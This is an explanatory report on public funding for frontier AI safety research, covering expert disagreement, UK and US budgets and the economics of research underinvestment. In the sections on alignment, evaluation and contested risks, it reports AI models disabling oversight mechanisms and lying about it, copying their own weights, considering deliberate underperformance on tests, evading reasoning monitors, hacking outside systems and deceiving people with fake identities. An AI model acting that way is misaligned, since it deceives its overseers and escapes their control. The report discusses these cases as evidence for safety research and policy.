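# Public funding for frontier AI safety research and reliance on experts when the risks are disputed

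## What is being decided, and what is in dispute?

Public funding for AI safety research is government spending on work that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Experts disagree sharply about how dangerous they are or will become, but governments have to set budgets and make rules in the meantime. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive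 data may leave people exposed.

When the risks of frontier AI are disputed, a government has to decide how much public money to spend on safety research and how much weight to give the judgement of experts. Public debate tends to treat these as one question. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists had to give warning before Congress regulated the industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. Both appealed to expert judgement to support restrictions on companies, which does not directly address how much to spend on research.

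Whether the warnings are right and whether to fund research are separate questions. A minister who thinks the alarmed experts are wrong may still want to fund research to find out. Economists call the expected improvement in a decision from what research may reveal the value of information. Another minister may accept every warning but still refuse the money, thinking that a law would do more good than research or that companies would do the work anyway. If companies would do it anyway, public money would merely replace private spending, which economists call crowding out. The opposite worry is that companies will do too little, since published safety findings are largely a public good (many can use them at once, and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay) and much of their benefit is a spillover, meaning it goes to people other than those who paid.

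Relying on experts requires knowing what they think as a group, which is difficult for AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus, by which he means general agreement among experts in a field as rigorous evidence accumulates. This differs from a vote or a text that delegates negotiate line by line. Many people produce evidence on AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* synthesises it, but Bommasani found no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy (he wrote before the United Nations formed its own scientific panel). So a government that consults an expert body, a standing or appointed group that assesses evidence for a government or the public, is likely to receive a careful account of where experts disagree.

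People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The magazine itself complains that interviewers believe industry insiders too readily, whether they boast or warn, and label outside critics as sceptics.

### What the money would buy

Safety research covers several kinds of work that have little in common. One is alignment, the attempt to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions, and its performance in training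 would not have revealed the difference.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), tested two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the steps a system would need to copy itself onto new computers without help. Both did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. Evaluation results go out of date quickly, and newer models have since replaced both of these. A deeper problem is that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so a reassuring score may show only how a model behaves during tests.

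Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal components to find out what produces its behaviour. A related, simpler method is to read the intermediate text that a "reasoning" model generates before its answer. Researchers testing OpenAI's o3 model gave it questions about dangerous subjects and told it that high scores might lead to the capability being removed. A passage in the intermediate text raised the possibility that this was an alignment test and that failing deliberately might be the way to get deployed. The method is fragile, however. Bengio and colleagues warn that training that penalises such behaviour can produce outputs that evade the monitor while the behaviour persists.

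Security research tries to stop attackers from stealing AI models and from using AI to break into other systems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent. These programs feed software masses of malformed input until something breaks, and they have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Attackers could download them for free, but so could defenders, who paid for much of their development and knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan want defenders to use AI in the same way, with expert teams staging attacks on hospitals, schools and power grids to find flaws before attackers do.

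Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The same essay proposes better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, so that a would-be attacker who has instructions, from a chatbot or a library, still cannot easily obtain the ingredients. Such screening is worth having even if AI adds nothing to the danger, whereas the value of much alignment research depends heavily on the claims in dispute.

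### How governments can pay

The most familiar form of public funding is the grant, where the state pays researchers in advance and bears the loss if the research fails. In September 2026, Canada and Germany jointly awarded C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI "designed to be trustworthy and safe", as The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* reported. A government can also employ researchers itself, and AISI is the leading example of such an in-house institute. Its findings can be uncomfortable for AI companies. In August 2026, it disclosed that Anthropic's most advanced model had, unprompted, used fake identities to deceive real people, according to Egan (2026) in *Godfather of AI*.

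A mission agency sits between the two. It gives a programme manager a goal, a budget and the authority to start and cancel outside contracts. Prizes and purchase commitments move the risk of failure onto the researchers. A prize pays only whoever solves a stated problem, and under a purchase commitment the state promises to pay a set price for a product that does not yet exist. Both need a criterion for success that an outsider can check. There is not yet an agreed test that shows a highly capable system is safe, so prizes probably suit narrower tasks than alignment, such as detecting a planted flaw in a model. A government can also provide time on publicly owned computers, which is useful to university groups that cannot afford to run large models themselves.

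### One claim at three levels

A contested risk is a possible harm on which informed people disagree about the facts, the probability or the acceptable level. Evidence that would settle one of these disagreements may not settle the others. One example is the risk that a future AI system could escape human control. Bengio and colleagues define this as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. In their analysis, this would require a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity.

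In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that existing systems could not combine such abilities and sustain their use. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their agents had hacked into outside systems, and the dispute moved to what those break-ins were evidence of. Hinton, interviewed by Egan, saw systems acquiring "more and more ability to escape control". *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed badly sealed test environments.

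The two readings are compatible, because a sandbox can leak and a system can also be disposed to look for the leak. LeCun's explanation concerns the environment, while Hinton's concerns the system's capability and, to a degree, its propensity. Researchers could partly separate the two explanations, for example by varying how well they seal the environment and recording how hard the system searches for a way out. Safety research has most to offer a government on questions of this kind, where specialist knowledge also matters most.

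People who agree on the facts may still give the outcome very different odds. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. Two months later, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), he spoke of something like a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20% within thirty years. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". At a constant rate, 10% a decade compounds to about 27% over thirty years (1 − 0.9³), which is higher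 than his earlier estimate. Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

These numbers refer to different events, over different periods, under different assumptions about policy, so their average would be meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a July 2024 essay (listed under their names in *At a glance*), arguing that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy at all. That is a fair warning against treating a hunch as a measurement. But a government still has to make some judgment of likelihood, since any budget for research on loss of control, including a budget of zero, implies some view of whether the danger is worth addressing.

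Even if everyone accepted one figure, say a 1% chance over ten years, they could still disagree about whether to run the risk, who should bear it, and how much liberty or medical progress to give up to reduce it. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it is "not acceptable" to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an intervention needs stronger justification the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary democratic procedure. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

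Expertise in AI does not give anyone special standing to decide how much risk is acceptable. Although Hinton knows far more than a voter about neural networks, he knows no more about how large a risk is worth taking for faster growth. A government could therefore reasonably rely heavily on specialists to judge what AI systems can do, more cautiously to estimate the odds of harm, and hardly at all to decide what risk is acceptable.

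### The main positions

Hinton and Bengio think catastrophe is possible and that the danger grows as AI becomes more capable. Hinton doubts that people can keep control of more intelligent systems simply by outthinking them, though he says nobody has a clue what AI will be like in ten years. Speaking for himself rather than for the report he chairs, Bengio told AFP in September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and needs treaties and institutions comparable to those for nuclear arms (The Straits Times).

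LeCun said in Paris in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul a month later, he called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI advances gradually across many fields and that no dominant system could appear all at once, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His view of the worst case is in the title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun now runs a company, AMI Labs, and promotes a rival architecture that builds an internal model of the physical world, so he has a stake in the answer, as do the company heads whose warnings he dismisses. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long shared LeCun's doubts about language models but has also called for regulation.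 These positions are consistent because a system may fall well short of human intelligence and still do harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to manage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, not to a rival species. Their follow-up guide, published in the newsletter of the same name in September 2025, argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, which gives society many places to intervene. It also argues that AI can be controlled without being aligned, and that this does not even seem particularly hard. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence against this view, since they happened during testing, before any deployment in the ordinary sense. A defender could reply that a better-sealed test environment is the sort of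 external control Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

The structure of the disagreement makes it hard for a government to compromise between these camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a small survey with a response rate of about 10%, found that experts' beliefs cluster into two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that their own view rests on a different causal account of how technology changes society, that a mixture of the two accounts may contradict itself, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They put more hope in policies that people in either camp can support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. As of May 2026, they had not seen concrete US federal action on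 these.

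## What do governments spend on AI safety research now?

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, its in-house institute for testing frontier models. The American counterpart, a small centre in the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year. Neither figure is its government's total spending on AI safety research. The British figure has no stated time period, the American centre also does work other than safety, and both governments fund related research under headings such as cybersecurity. Estimates of a country's total spending therefore depend a good deal on what is counted.

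### Britain

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described AISI as the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI now tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

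The extra £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). HM Treasury did not say how many years this money covers, although it spread £23 million for the AI Economics Institute over three years. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies AISI's budget is about $80 million, or £60 million at the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). If AISI spent the new money in a single year, its budget would triple to about £180 million. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year, a rise of two-thirds.

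The same announcement included three other security programmes. A biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, of which £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The rest goes to monitoring for pathogens and developing medical countermeasures. A "National Cyber Shield" gets £60 million to build AI agents that defend computer systems. A further £70 million funds a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

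The total is £120 million if only AISI is counted, £285 million if biosecurity is included, and £415 million if the two cyber programmes are included as well. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added all four lines, and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, gave "£415m+" for AI security in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

Much of the additional £295 million is hard to call safety research. A laboratory that spots outbreaks early, like the screening of orders for synthetic biological material, would be useful whether or not AI adds to the danger. The argument for including the laboratory is that it might also limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack. Most of the cyber money pays for building and running defences, which is valuable but only partly research. The total is therefore £120 million or £415 million, depending on whether the additional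 money is counted.

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) listed £40 million in the 28 October Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit deals more directly with the disputed risks of frontier AI than a pathogen laboratory does, but its work is closer to policing than to science. *Budget comments* also listed £154 million for cyber defences, which may include some or all of the £130 million for the shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

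Some safety research is also funded through programmes with other purposes. HM Treasury gave £60 million to a procurement scheme that covers both health care and "AI security, assurance and safe adoption", without a breakdown between the two. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* covers aims ranging from shorter hospital waiting lists to stronger national security. The Laboratory for AI Security Research is easy to identify but small. The Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* announced it in November 2024, with £8.22 million of initial government funding. An accurate national total would require checking the mixed-purpose programmes project by project.

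### The Alignment Project

AISI also takes part in a fund, launched in 2025, that pools money from governments, companies and charities. The fund awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Recipients can also get computing time and advice from AISI's alignment researchers, and private investors may back work with commercial uses.

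The public contributors include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, the research council body UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contribute from industry, and the philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. No single company chooses which projects go ahead, but the companies still have an interest in the results, since some of the research may show that their products are hard to control.

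The pooled funding makes national spending hard to add up. The AI Security Institute gives a total of £27 million but not each contributor's share, so the same money could be counted in British, Canadian and Australian figures, in a company's account of its safety work and in an estimate of philanthropy.

The £27 million is also not an annual rate. By August 2026 applications had closed, and AISI thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. The October announcement included no money specifically for alignment grants. Canada and Germany awarded C$300 million to a single organisation, Bengio's LawZero, which is several times the total for the first round.

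### The United States

The Biden administration set up the American centre as the US AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

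The renamed centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress's spending deal for 2026 gave NIST $55 million for AI research, of which up to $10 million could go to the centre, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

*NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts the centre's current budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the agency's whole AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, with 34 more posts. Both increases are $17 million, so the administration in effect wants to expand the centre and hold NIST's other AI work at about $45 million.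 It also wants to cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though about $660 million of that cut comes from one-off projects that Congress added in 2026.

Not all of the $28 million would be for safety. The first purpose Gates and Szakal listed was to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats came second, along with the analysis of Chinese models. The same test can serve both aims, since officials can learn about both safety and a competitor by studying a Chinese model's vulnerabilities. But comparing the $28 million with AISI's budget means comparing two institutions with different jobs.

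Congress has not approved the increase. The Senate's version of the annual spending bill, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, well above the administration's request, according to the committee's Republican summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which lists no amount for CAISSI. The summary in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, alongside quantum science and weather forecasting. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that by mid-November the committee's chair had set no date to debate its bills, and that a stopgap law was funding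 the government until 11 December.

A separate bill would give the centre a basis in law. At present the executive can rename or reorganise it more or less at will. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill, H.R. 9363, on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill authorises $20 million a year, but the appropriations committees would still need to grant the money each year. It must also pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in January 2027, or it will lapse.

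The centre has problems besides funding. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the next resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

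Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the vacancy, because both officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A better-funded centre that published nothing might advise the president well, but legislators and outside scientists could not check its advice.

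### The figures side by side

The table lists the main sums for Britain and the United States, the joint Canadian and German award, and the pooled fund. It is not a world total, because it omits the European Union and Japan. Australia and ARIA appear only as contributors to the Alignment Project.

| Funder | Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About £60m a year (implied) | Before the October 2026 increase | AISI's existing work | Associated Press, at the exchange rate in Reuters |
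| UK | £120m extra | Announced October 2026, no period given | AISI: testing, research, technical standards | HM Treasury |
| UK | £165m | Announced October 2026, no period given | AI Biosecurity Lab, pathogen monitoring, countermeasures | HM Treasury |
| UK | £60m and £70m | Announced October 2026, no period given | Cyber shield and vulnerability centre | HM Treasury |
| UK | £40m | Budget of October 2026 | Investigating and responding to rogue-agent incidents | Professional Security |
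| UK | £8.22m | Initial funding, from November 2024 | Laboratory for AI Security Research | Cabinet Office |
| US | $10m | Fiscal 2026 | CAISSI, all purposes | FedScoop |
| US | $28m | Fiscal 2027, requested only | CAISSI, all purposes | Gates and Szakal |
| US | $56m | Fiscal 2026 | All of NIST's AI work, including CAISSI | NIST |
| Canada and Germany | C$300m | Announced September 2026 | LawZero's work on trustworthy AI | The Straits Times |
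| Governments, companies and charities | Over £27m | First round, from 2025 | Alignment Project grants | AI Security Institute |

The rows overlap and mix annual budgets with one-off awards, so the total would mean little. But on any reasonable reading, the British institute has several times as much money as the American one, although the leading American companies build most of the models that both test.

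Washington is willing to spend on AI, despite its small budget for the centre. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reported a commitment 500 times CAISSI's annual budget, in a year when the White House's science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall. That money is for using AI to do science, not for finding out whether AI is safe.

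### Private money

Companies are already funding part of the British programme, mostly in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in resources, twice what the government is contributing. EconoTimes reports that this support consists of computing time, credits for using the companies' models, privileged access and technical help, with no cash grants. Honouring a credit probably costs the company less than its face value, because the price of using a model includes a share of the cost of developing it. The contribution may still be worth its full value to the laboratory if it would otherwise have bought the same services.

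Companies' spending on the safety of their own models is harder to establish. Reuters compared the British package, about £600 million including its industrial and regional programmes, with Anthropic's operating expenses of more than $12 billion in the previous year. The Anthropic figure gives a sense of scale, but it covers everything the company does. It does not show how much went to alignment or evaluation, or how much of that work Anthropic would have needed anyway to sell a reliable product.

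Public funding for AI safety research is often compared with the industry's capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of it for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Even the £415 million count, about $555 million, is less than a tenth of one percent of that. The comparison is loose because capital spending buys data centres, chips and land that will last for years, and much of it serves cloud customers, advertising and search. Some of the new data centres will also run safety experiments. Safety research mostly needs skilled people and some computing time, so it would not have to grow in step with construction. The ratio shows that public funding is small relative to the industry's spending, but not how large it should be.

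### Who is asking for more

Some of the pressure for bigger public budgets comes from industry. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, the Associated Press reported, and techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the Budget. Companies have their own reasons to want this, since a respected government tester can reassure customers and a voluntary test is less burdensome than a licence. But a better-funded tester is also more likely to find something embarrassing, as AISI did in August with Anthropic's most advanced model.

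In Washington, support crosses party lines. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science policy office, told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He stressed that hiring is difficult because the people who can test frontier models could easily earn more at the companies that build them. He wants specialists to join the government temporarily for "tours of duty". The hiring difficulty suggests that part of a larger budget would go on higher salaries for the same kind of expert, so testing might not increase in proportion.

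Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million a year, ten times its present budget and five times what his own bill provides. He offered an amendment for that amount when the science committee considered the bill, but withdrew it because, FedScoop reported, he did not think anyone could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus.

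## Which safety research would companies not pay for themselves?

Frontier AI companies already employ safety researchers and have far more money than any government institute. The case for public funding therefore depends on whether there is research that these companies would not do, or would do but not share. Economists worked out how to identify such research long before AI companies existed.

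### Why firms spend too little

Richard Nelson made the argument in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow developed it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats research as the production of information. Passing information on costs almost nothing, so society gains most if everyone can use it for free, but a company that gives its results away earns nothing from them. If the company tries to sell the results, buyers cannot judge what they are worth until they have seen them, and then they no longer need to pay.

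Patents only partly solve this. Arrow imagines tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. The discoverer might charge people who use that metal in hot places, but another inventor who reads the result and tries related metals also benefits, and no workable law could make everyone who later builds on the result pay for it.

Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $3 million to each of six companies. Together they would gain $18 million, so the work is worth doing, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. Benefits to the public make the work more valuable still, but do not reduce that loss. Arrow concluded that a market economy underinvests in research, most of all in basic research, whose results are mainly useful for further research.

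In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stands by most of his early work but argues that market failure alone cannot explain what universities do well. He had also assumed that basic researchers pay little attention to practical uses, until he studied the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, a company laboratory, had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. The puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel prize. Much alignment research is similar, because its puzzles come from large models that only a few companies can build. Academic researchers may therefore need access to those models as much as they need grants.

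Companies have two further reasons to spend too little on safety research. First, the harm from an accident falls mostly on outsiders. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) discusses "judgment-proof" companies, whose assets could not cover the damage they might cause. A company with $50 billion in assets that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Second, safety research takes time, and Trout describes a race for market share that distorts how AI companies spend their research money. A company that delays a release for three months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while its competitors can use whatever it publishes.

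### Who gains from which research

The argument for public funding is weakest for research on product reliability. A developer whose coding agent deletes customers' files will lose sales, so it has good reason to fix the problem. Companies also have reason to protect their models' weights from theft, because the weights are among their most valuable assets. But a thief could use the weights to hurt people who have no dealings with the company, and the company has less reason to consider that harm.

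Companies have more mixed incentives to test for dangerous capabilities, since a bad result may delay a product or draw a regulator's attention. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues point out in *Expert Survey* (2025) that developers may want to understate what their models can do. That gives them a reason to underinvest in detecting "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Some companies, including Anthropic, have still worked on detecting it.

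Shared test methods are closer to a pure public good, and they become more useful as more developers adopt them, because the results can then be compared. A company can pay for independent checking, as it pays financial auditors, but it cannot do the checking itself, and an auditor who depends on the company for future work may be lenient. By Arrow's reasoning, the case for public funding is strongest for basic theory about how models learn, because it could apply to everyone's models and may take years to become useful.

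### What specialists would fund first

Companies may also neglect research because it is unpromising. To find out which work specialists thought most promising, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research between December 2024 and March 2025. The 53 who took part were encouraged to rate only the areas they knew well.

Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the top six areas and one lower-ranked area that many people rated.

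| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting what new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, plot, manipulate people or recognise their own circumstances | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
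| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 14 | Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |

The exact ranking means little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. The survey also left out 29 areas that had too few ratings. The results for the sixth and fourteenth areas, which both concern testing, are more reliable. Respondents were probably rating their own fields, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

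Theoretical topics, such as how a model's training procedure shapes what it learns, ranked near the bottom of the survey. This seems to conflict with Arrow, but the survey did not cover which work companies would fund anyway, and its two-year limit puts theory at a disadvantage. Together, the two sources make a stronger case for tests and monitoring than for theory in general, because experts rate tests and monitoring highly and companies have only partial reasons to fund them. The survey also found important work that $10 million would barely advance. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and its weights, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programmes for such security work.

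### Would public money add anything?

A critic could reply that the market already rewards safety. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about AI risks is a major barrier to adoption by large businesses. To keep sales up, some suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities against losses, which gives those suppliers a direct interest in preventing accidents.

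Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, E − λσ, where σ measures how much the return could vary and λ measures how much the investor dislikes variation. A product with an expected profit of $100 million, a σ of $40 million and a λ of 0.5 is worth $80 million to its maker. If reliability research halved σ, the product would be worth $90 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $10 million for the research. But the formula counts only the company's own returns, so it leaves out harm to other people that never costs the company anything.

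A bad accident at one company could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. Trout treats this as a collective action problem, because each company's caution partly protects its rivals. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for reliability and much security work, but much less reason to pay for research that mainly benefits competitors or the public.

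Even where companies spend too little, public money might crowd out what they do spend. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed the statistical evidence in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* and called the findings "ambivalent". They also criticised researchers for not saying clearly enough what experiment they had in mind. That matters because a company that receives a grant and then spends more on research might have spent more anyway. Later studies typically find that subsidies stimulate private research, in contrast to the earlier finding that they often crowd it out.

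Open research can make private research more worthwhile, probably in part because companies need their own researchers to understand and use what others discover. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) also emphasises that open, exploratory research guides private work on applications, and plays down the risk that it competes with that work.

This evidence concerns research in general, and AI safety may be different because specialists are scarce. A government that hires an alignment researcher away from a company may only move the work, without increasing the total. Even then, the public may gain if the researcher can now publish or test several companies' models. Paying a company to make its own product more reliable would be much harder to justify.

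A more awkward objection is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also easier to sell. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, which can happen without any intent to mislead. If scores on a safety test rise whenever models become generally more capable, companies will raise them without public help, and a grant to improve them may only speed up the race to build more capable models. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey similarly worried that research to forecast new abilities, the survey's top-ranked area, could also help developers produce them.

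When choosing projects, funders can check that a safety result would still hold when comparing two equally capable models, and that developers would not pay for the work as ordinary product improvement. Independent tests and weight security usually meet these criteria more easily than better training methods do. Some useful alignment work will fail the second criterion, because a model that does what people intend is a better product. Excluding everything with commercial value would therefore exclude some of the research most relevant to loss of control.

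Many taxpayers will still resent paying for research that helps some of the world's richest companies. The best answer is that the research is mainly meant to protect people outside those companies, who would remain exposed if the government refused to fund it. This is a good reason to fund the research, but not necessarily with taxpayers' money, since a government could organise it and charge the industry.

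### Making industry pay

The most direct way to do that is a levy. Companies would pay into a fund at a set rate, and people independent of them would choose the projects. No company could save money by waiting for a rival to do the research. A levy of 0.1% on the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 would raise about $725 million, more than Britain's whole AI security package. But it would also tax data centres that have little to do with frontier models, and miss AI companies that rent their computing power. A tax on AI chips might be better targeted. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether such a tax should fund safety research. A flat levy would not reward caution, because careful and reckless companies would pay the same rate.

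Legal liability rewards caution if victims can show who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Compulsory insurance helps ensure that the company can pay, and its premiums make the company pay regularly for a distant risk. But insurance can make people careless. Arrow observed that even a limited fire policy weakens the motive to prevent fires. Insurers can respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer, inspecting safety practices, or charging careless customers more, and some have paid for safety research. Their record is mixed, as Trout acknowledges, since they have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged box-ticking.

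Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few major developers. Developers could not satisfy the mandate with an insurer that covers only its owner. A mutual would save money from any discovery that made its members' models safer, so it would have reason to fund research that no member would fund alone. However, it would have to set premiums with little history of large AI accidents, and no payout could compensate people for a permanent loss of human control.

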